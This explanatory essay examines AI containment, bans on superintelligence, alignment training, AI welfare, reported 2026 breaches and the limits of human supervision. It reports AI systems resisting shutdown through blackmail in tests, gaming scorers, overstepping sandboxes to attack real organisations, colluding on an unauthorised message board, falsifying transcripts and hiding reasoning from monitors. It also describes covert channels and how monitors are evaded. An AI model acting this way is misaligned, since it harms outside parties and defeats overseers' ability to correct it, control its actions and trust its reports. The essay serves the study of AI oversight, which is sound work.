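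The last two rules can't cover a covert channel that nobody has noticed. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its computer's cooling fan and uses it to send signals in Morse code. A system that understood its hardware better than its designers did might find channels they had never considered.

Even if the designers closed every covert channel, they would have to leave a legitimate one open, or the system would be useless. They could make that channel very narrow, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers, but a 3,000-character page is about 24,000 bits as ordinary computer text, so getting one page out would take about 24,000 questions. Operators who want useful answers will soon allow longer ones.

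People then act on those answers, which lets the system affect the world without escaping. The risk is manageable when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it. But people would want a superintelligence's help with problems like economic policy and long-term military planning, where nobody can check the answers that way.

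Aguirre would object to strict containment even if the barriers held. Once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to leak or steal it. He therefore considers it dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe. He also thinks a well-controlled superintelligence would frighten every country that didn't control it and give those countries a strong reason to seize or sabotage it. He knows of no institution that could house it "without inviting immediate attack".

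### What they would ban and what they would allow

Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and, for now, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. The Future of Life Institute uses these three properties to sort systems into tiers, and Aguirre proposes the same limits on computing power as the institute's top tier.

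He would enforce those limits through advanced chips, because only a few companies make them. Chips can have security features like those that let an owner lock a stolen phone. One would require a new licence after a set amount of computing, so a regulator could stop a model by refusing to issue one. Another would locate a chip by timing its reply to a signed message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away.

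Aguirre admits that the limits would become less effective over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, and regulators would have to lower the limit a hundredfold to keep restricting it.

He would still allow what he calls "Tool AI", which includes any system strong in at most two of the three properties, though those strong in two would need careful management. He would also let developers combine several limited programs into a more capable system, as long as people could follow how the parts worked together. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost". He is open to building AGI eventually, if scientists learn how to control it and people around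 the world have had a say.

Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a narrower ban. The United States would outlaw the development of superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty with other countries. If someone outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, its members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. AI short of superintelligence, including today's models, would stay legal. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urges governments to act before another "warning shot".

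Zhang Hongjiang doubted that countries could police AI as they police nuclear weapons, because software leaves no traces for satellites to find. Miotti replies, in effect, that data centres do leave traces. They can use as much power as a small city, and their chips come from a supply chain in which one company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need access to the building, or chips like the ones Aguirre describes. Miotti expects monitoring to become harder within years as AI needs less hardware.

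Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he recalls that some scientists feared the first nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He argues that leading AI scientists have no such calculation and are warning that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The comparison is a good reason to demand better evidence before building a superintelligence, but a missing calculation doesn't show that the risk is high.

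Aguirre and Browne would both lift the ban once scientists knew how to build such systems safely. Yampolskiy's position leaves little room for lifting it, because he thinks the control problem has no solution for an AI that improves itself. His argument does not support banning programs that are too limited to improve themselves.

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed bans, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The British MP Alex Sobel introduced one bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in Congress. No country has yet passed such a law.

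*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, objects that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Governments did something close to this in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. But they could describe the weapon they were banning, whereas nobody can say exactly when a very capable model becomes a superintelligence, and a company could always claim that its model hadn't become one. Aguirre's limits on computing avoid this dispute because an inspector can count operations. However, they may ban some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

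### Controlling what a system can do or what it wants

People who would rather make AI's aims trustworthy than rely on containment often use a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Capability control* limits what a system can do, for example by isolating it, keeping it weak or setting tripwires that shut it down. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals. Similarly, a shop owner can lock the takings in a safe or hire people who don't steal.

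Bostrom considers capability control a temporary supplement to motivation selection. A given barrier becomes less effective as the system behind it becomes more capable. People will also presumably want to use a superintelligence some day, and once they let it do important work in the world, they will depend on its aims. They can't easily learn those aims by confining it, because a system that wanted to get out would have good reason to behave well.

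In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains how developers might shape those aims. He divides the danger into two claims, that superintelligent AI agents might become able to take power from humanity permanently and that they might want to. Many people find the first claim far-fetched, and he asks them to consider how worried they would be if it were true. Humanity's safety would then depend on the agents choosing not to take power.

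Developers can't directly test the choice they care about most. If they gave a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over and it took the opportunity, they couldn't correct their mistake. They have to study the system where it can do little harm, and then predict how it will behave where it could do a great deal. In the essay on which he based the talk, Carlsmith divides this work into four steps:

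1. Get the system to follow instructions in safe situations, and measure accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking its obedience.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions in dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

Containment is useful in this plan because it creates the safe situations. Carlsmith now has a professional stake in this approach. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", the company's statement of how the model should behave.

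AI companies also hope that each generation of AI will help them align the next. Aguirre thinks this assumes what it needs to prove, and he extends his fern story to explain why. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company's behaviour would still depend on how much its leaders and shareholders cared about ferns. This objection is weaker if AI companies can test whether the instructions survive each step, which is roughly what Carlsmith wants them to learn to do.

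### Whether alignment training carries over

Experiments can partly test Carlsmith's third step. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem Anthropic had found in its own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are short pieces of words.

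| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in situations much like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a *person* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

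The advice examples never put the AI itself in a dilemma, but they improved its behaviour as much as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

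Training on situations like the tests helped less than the scores suggest, since the model trained on advice did better in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had also used test-like examples to train a public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So when a developer trains a model on its own test, the test can stop detecting a problem that is still there.

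These results are encouraging for Carlsmith's plan, but both the training and the tests took place in what he would call safe situations. The model had no real power over anyone, so the experiments could not show what it would do with such power. The experiments also mostly used models smaller than Anthropic's largest. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action, and that aligning a superintelligence remains an unsolved problem.

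Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

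The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some doesn't. They don't fully understand why their best methods work, so they can't be sure the same methods will work on a much more capable model. Lindsey's account deserves extra weight because it is an admission from a company that would benefit from saying its training works.

Carlsmith's second step, making sure a model isn't faking, may also be getting harder. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly.

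### Whether confinement could wrong the system

Containment also faces the moral objection that confining an AI system might wrong it if the system had interests of its own. In their 2025 paper *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims identify confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as things that could harm such a system. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that all four are standard tools of AI oversight. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds deception to the list, because many safety tests mislead the model about its situation.

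Nobody knows whether any AI has interests. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites expert estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and a 50% chance that it will by 2050. These estimates are opinions on a question science can't yet settle. But people usually take precautions against a 4.5% chance of doing serious harm, at least if the precautions are easy to take.

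The duty to protect people, whose interests nobody doubts, holds while an AI's moral status is uncertain and would still hold if the AI were known to have interests. Health authorities, for example, can quarantine travellers who have rights and have done nothing wrong, but they need evidence of a danger, must treat the travellers decently, and must release them when the danger has passed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise argues that balancing rights and following due process could reconcile rights for AI with safety.

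Some of the resulting duties would cost little. A developer could store a retired model instead of deleting it, and restart it if evidence later showed that it had interests. Other duties would conflict with safety. If developers stopped misleading models in tests, for example, they would lose evidence about how the models behave when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

Letting AI systems take control might not be good for AI systems either. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power might care as little about other AI systems as it did about people.

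The welfare objection applies equally to the alternative of shaping an AI's aims. Training modifies an AI, and making a mind want whatever suits its owner may be as troubling as locking it up. The surest way to avoid the problem is not to build systems that might have interests, which gives supporters of a ban another argument.

### What imperfect barriers are worth

Supporters of containment can accept much of this criticism. They need only claim that a barrier can hold today's systems for long enough to be useful, not that it would hold a superintelligence for ever. Yampolskiy himself hopes that a good confinement protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues for delaying superintelligence to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it poses.

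If a system tries to get past a barrier and fails, its developers also learn something about its aims before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's work on blackmail began in much this way, with tests in which the model could threaten only a fictional engineer. If the model had first tried blackmail in a customer's office, the company would have learned the same thing, but there would have been a real victim.

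The alternatives to containment aren't ready. A ban on superintelligence would not cover existing models that can break into computer systems, and alignment training has improved those models without making them reliable. Until one of the alternatives works, developers need some way to limit the damage when a model misbehaves.

If developers spend the extra time making their models more capable and learn little about the models' aims, the same barriers will have to hold stronger systems that nobody understands any better. That is a reason to combine containment with alignment research, and perhaps with a ban. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have asked for all three. They signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025 and, a year later, the scientists' letter in support of air gaps and more alignment research.

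## Whether containment holds in practice

Barriers can give alignment research more time only if they hold against the models that companies are testing now, and in 2026 several barriers failed. The best-documented failures all happened in tests of hacking ability, in which the developer tells a model to break into a practice target. The developer also leaves off some of the public version's safeguards to find out what the model can do.

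### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test that ran agents in sandboxes with internet access turned off, where most were supposed to work alone. The sandboxes were still connected to a shared internal service that supplied software, and that service was online, so the barrier was well short of an air gap.

In one case, containment and supervision both failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI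 studying the agents' records.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% communicated and 3.5% attacked. But the agents didn't act independently. Of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because the scorer never ran the check they were trying to get around.

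Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and sees it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things "that no human directed". It also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become comparably capable soon, and better barriers at OpenAI would not contain them.

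California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

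He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Each description suits the side that gives it, because OpenAI looks more at fault if the attack was foreseeable and less at fault if all its rivals share the problem.

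### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models got into the real systems of other organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the report had noticed anything.

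Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. One model copied data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another put a malicious program on a public software site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

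Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Few of them tell Claude to break into anything, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three incidents. The runs also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far longer than most conversations.

For these reasons the rate in general use should be much lower, but there are also many more runs. If the rate were a thousand times lower and people started 100 million agent runs a day, there would still be about four incidents a day.

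The rate also depends on which runs go into the count. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the first figure, even though Anthropic had found one more incident.

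The most useful figure would be the attack rate among runs in which the barrier had a gap. If the connection was open in 1,000 of the original 141,006 runs, for example, Claude used it to attack someone in 0.6% of them. Anthropic later recreated the situation with a task that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

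The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. Still, the low original rate is not good evidence that the models would have held back. It was probably low mainly because few runs combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't solve inside the test.

### Ordinary lapses or growing capability

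One explanation for these events is that the companies neglected ordinary security. OpenAI had several warnings. Axios reported that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in May, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff, who decided the test didn't need to stop. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the company believes none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

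The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that frontier models are not escaping, and that the settings where companies deliberately remove restrictions are less controlled than anyone assumed. If so, the remedies are familiar, such as the more isolated sandboxes OpenAI is building. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of good practices.

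The other explanation is that models are getting better at finding ways through barriers. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws that an ordinary security check would probably have missed. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July and had rebuilt the shared service by 8 July, but agents got past the repair and were back online the same day. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board and weren't trying to stop agents from communicating. Nobody knows how long a repair aimed at the whole problem would have lasted.

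Containment that works for one agent may also fail for a thousand. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

To breach containment, a model must be inclined to use a gap as well as able to get through it. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching answers by unintended routes. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that description after a longer analysis found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic later tested one of its new automated monitors on the record of the malicious program case, and the model's written reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion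 that nothing real was at stake. Another kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. The newer Claude models misbehaved less often, so models don't necessarily become harder to contain with each generation.

Ordinary lapses explain Anthropic's cases fairly well, since the connection was already open. They explain only part of OpenAI's case, where staff missed warnings but the agents also defeated controls that were in place. None of these incidents tested a working air gap, so they are weak evidence against the arrangement that the 420 scientists asked for in October.

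The two explanations lead to different expectations for the next two years:

| What to watch until the end of 2028 | If ordinary lapses are the main cause | If growing capability is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million test runs | They fall as companies improve their test sites, and stay low when stronger models arrive | They fall at first, then rise with each stronger generation |
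| What investigators find | Known mistakes, such as an open connection or an ignored alert | Flaws that nobody knew about, in environments that had passed inspection |
| Careful and careless companies | Careful companies have far fewer failures | Companies with equally capable models fail about equally often |
| Air gaps | They hold unless someone breaks the rules | Some fail even though everyone followed the rules |

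A rise in total failures would fit both columns, since companies will run more tests and search their records more thoroughly. A company can also use its best model to look for holes in a sandbox before testing anything in it, so barriers might keep up even if models become much better at attacking them.

### What computability theory rules out

Some computer scientists argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible even in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) start from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

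The argument extends this from finishing to doing harm:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
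4. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes. Applying the checker to the new program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the perfect checker doesn't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that no procedure can contain it. But they define containment unusually, as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. An air gap isn't meant to do the second part. They even begin their argument by imagining a perfect box and asking whether experts in that safe setting could work out when to let the machine out. The theorem therefore limits how well anyone can decide what to release, but leaves open how strong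 a barrier can be.

The authors accept that approximate checking is possible, but with an error rate that is very small at best and never zero. They also note that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that a superintelligence would warrant the same confidence.

A checker can err only on the side of caution by refusing every program it can't clear. For example, it could run each program in a sealed copy of the real setting for up to a million steps, approve those that finish without doing harm, and refuse the rest. It would never approve a harmful program, provided it detected harm and the real run matched the trial, but it would also refuse every harmless program that needs more than a million steps.

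According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), no checker for a sufficiently general AI can be infallible, approve every safe system and finish in a practical amount of time all at once. A cautious checker rejects some safe systems, which makes AI less useful but no more dangerous. Its weak point is that the trial must match real use, and models can increasingly tell the two apart.

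Another reply is that engineers don't need to check every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on risks to human survival, compares the theorem to a limit in mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Similarly, engineers can establish facts about a particular program, and could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Such an AI would be hard to sell today, since much of an agent's value comes from writing and running new programs.

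A limit on running time removes the halting problem. If operators always stop a system after a fixed number of steps, it is certain to finish, and someone could in principle check it by trying every possible input. But there are far too many inputs to try, since even a single page of text can take more than 10⁷²⁰⁰ forms.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose avoiding that search by building AI from operations already proven to be aligned and requiring it to stop after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one fixed system may no longer hold after the system modifies itself. He shows that no procedure can decide in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. This is a good reason to treat a safety certificate as void after each update. Developers can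 freeze a model and check every new version, but this would not work for a system that rewrites itself without waiting for approval.

None of this predicts how often a competent laboratory's barriers will fail. The failures of 2026 came from open connections, missed alerts and software flaws, and people can count how often those happen.

### What would settle it

The October letter called for an international body to record containment failures. To settle the dispute, a public register would also have to state how many runs each company carried out, because five failures in a million runs is a better record than two in a thousand. Each entry should describe the barrier, the model, the safeguards in use and how long the failure went unnoticed. Otherwise readers would be comparing air gaps with sandboxes connected to the internet.

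One company's figures are usually too small to show a trend. Suppose a company has six failures in 141,000 runs, improves its security, and then has three in the next 141,000. If the improvements had done nothing, a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in four. If several companies pooled ten times as many runs and the failures fell from 60 to 30, that chance would be about one in a thousand.

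This calculation treats failures as independent, which they often aren't. Four of Anthropic's runs attacked the same company in the same test, and OpenAI's agents got one another involved. The register should therefore count separate incidents as well as runs.

It would also have to record how thoroughly each company looked for incidents. As The Next Web points out, a duty to report begins only when the company knows about an incident, and Anthropic took until August to find the one from January. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs, as with the hospital's prescriptions. The records also have to be accurate. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.

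Companies may also decide that it is safer not to look for problems, because publishing what they find gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them. Bonta's lawsuit, for example, cites problems that OpenAI had itself disclosed. A register would work better if the penalty for failing to search were larger than the penalty for reporting a failure.

The numbers would show whether failures were becoming more common, but explaining the failures takes an investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active in each incident and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to examine the company's four incidents.

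Developers could also test the capability explanation directly by putting successive generations of models in identical sandboxes, inside a larger air-gapped environment, and recording which ones escaped their sandbox. If newer models regularly got through barriers that had held older ones, maintaining the barriers more carefully would not be enough. The main difficulty would be making the environment realistic enough that the models didn't treat it as a test.

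## Whether human supervisors catch what goes wrong

Most forms of supervision depend on a person noticing a fault and acting on it. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool alerted staff, but they let the test continue.

One reason supervisors miss errors is automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the dose a program suggests although it is too high. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects supervisors to be aware of the bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily correct it.

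### Why better machines make supervision harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. In the industrial plants she wrote about, designers automated as much as they could and kept an operator in case something went wrong. The operator had to do the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate and watch the machine the rest of the time.

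Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a process may have become an inexperienced one. Yet when the operator does have to take over, something has probably gone wrong in an unusual way. In a passage that Inner Airmanship (2018) reproduces, Bainbridge argues that the job then calls for more skill than usual. Automation therefore takes away the routine work that would have prepared operators for the rare, hard cases they still have to handle.

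Her argument shows that the human backup is weaker than it looks, and that it gets weaker the longer the machine works well. It doesn't show that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall, since the machine may prevent far more accidents than the operator could.

Programmers who use AI report something similar. In a survey described in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93% said AI had solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug.

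### Experiments with doctors and programmers

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

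*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free AI advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice was sometimes wrong. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right only about 62% of the time when its advice was wrong. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

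In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin disease. The doctors answered first, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the AI helped them overall.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor gave up the right answer. Doctors gave in far more often when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer (15 times out of 23) than when they thought none did (2 out of 25). These numbers are small, but they suggest that showing sources, which is meant to help people check an AI, can also make its mistakes more convincing.

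Other medical studies report much lower rates of harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found in a trial that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations.

Much of the difference arises because both percentages include the cases in which the AI was right and there was nothing to catch. Measured that way, Chanda's doctors also look safe, because they went from right to wrong in only 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should look at the 3%, but if it is counting on its doctors to stop the tool's mistakes, the relevant figure is 17 out of 48.

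Programmers did no better. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short AI-written statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident about both kinds. Plain-English explanations didn't help, and incomplete ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

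Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but people still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

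The same people readily saw a problem when an automatic check failed and a comment pointed to it. They often missed problems that no check flagged, which are the ones a human supervisor is there to find.

All of these were experiments, so nobody got hurt if a participant was careless. On the other hand, in some of them the researchers planted errors in a third to a half of the tasks. Real errors are usually rarer, and people at work may be less alert for them.

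### When adding a person makes the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

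The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When the person was, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both effects with equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

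Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that how well people judge when to overrule an AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most human oversight works.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so the exact figures may change. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, although this was a correlation.

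As AI improves, it will outperform its supervisors at more tasks, and a supervisor who overrules it freely will more often make things worse. But the experiments measured average performance, and a supervisor who prevents one disaster may still be well worth having despite introducing a few small errors. This is a reason for supervisors to look for disasters and leave the AI's ordinary decisions alone.

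### How many alarms people can check

Nobody can check everything a large group of agents does, so companies use automatic screens to choose which actions people see. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the screen flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. People would then have about 10,000 flagged actions to review each day, of which 9 would be harmful.

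It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 10,000 (1%) of the other 999,990. Reviewers get about 10,000 flags a day, of which about one in 1,100 is real. At three minutes each, checking a day's flags takes about 500 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of this a day, the company needs 83 reviewers. Each would check about 120 flags a day and see a real one roughly every nine working days.

The reviewers probably wouldn't stay alert. When Kaufman and Murali piloted their experiment, programmers began to lose attention after 10 items. The programmers recognised roughly half of the incorrect statements. If the reviewers recognised half of the nine real flags each day, they would stop 4.5 of the 10 harmful actions.

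A screen that caught every harmful action would add only one real flag and barely change the workload. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more. The work would fall to about 50 hours a day, and one flag in 112 would be real.

The company could also review only high-stakes actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to security settings. Suppose these make up 2% of all actions and include 8 of the 10 harmful ones.

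| | All actions | High-stakes actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions screened each day | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 8 |
| Flags to check | About 10,009 | About 207 |
| Real flags | 9, or one in 1,100 | About 7, or one in 29 |
| Work at three minutes a flag | 500 hours | 10 hours |
| Harmful actions that no reviewer sees | 1 | About 3 |

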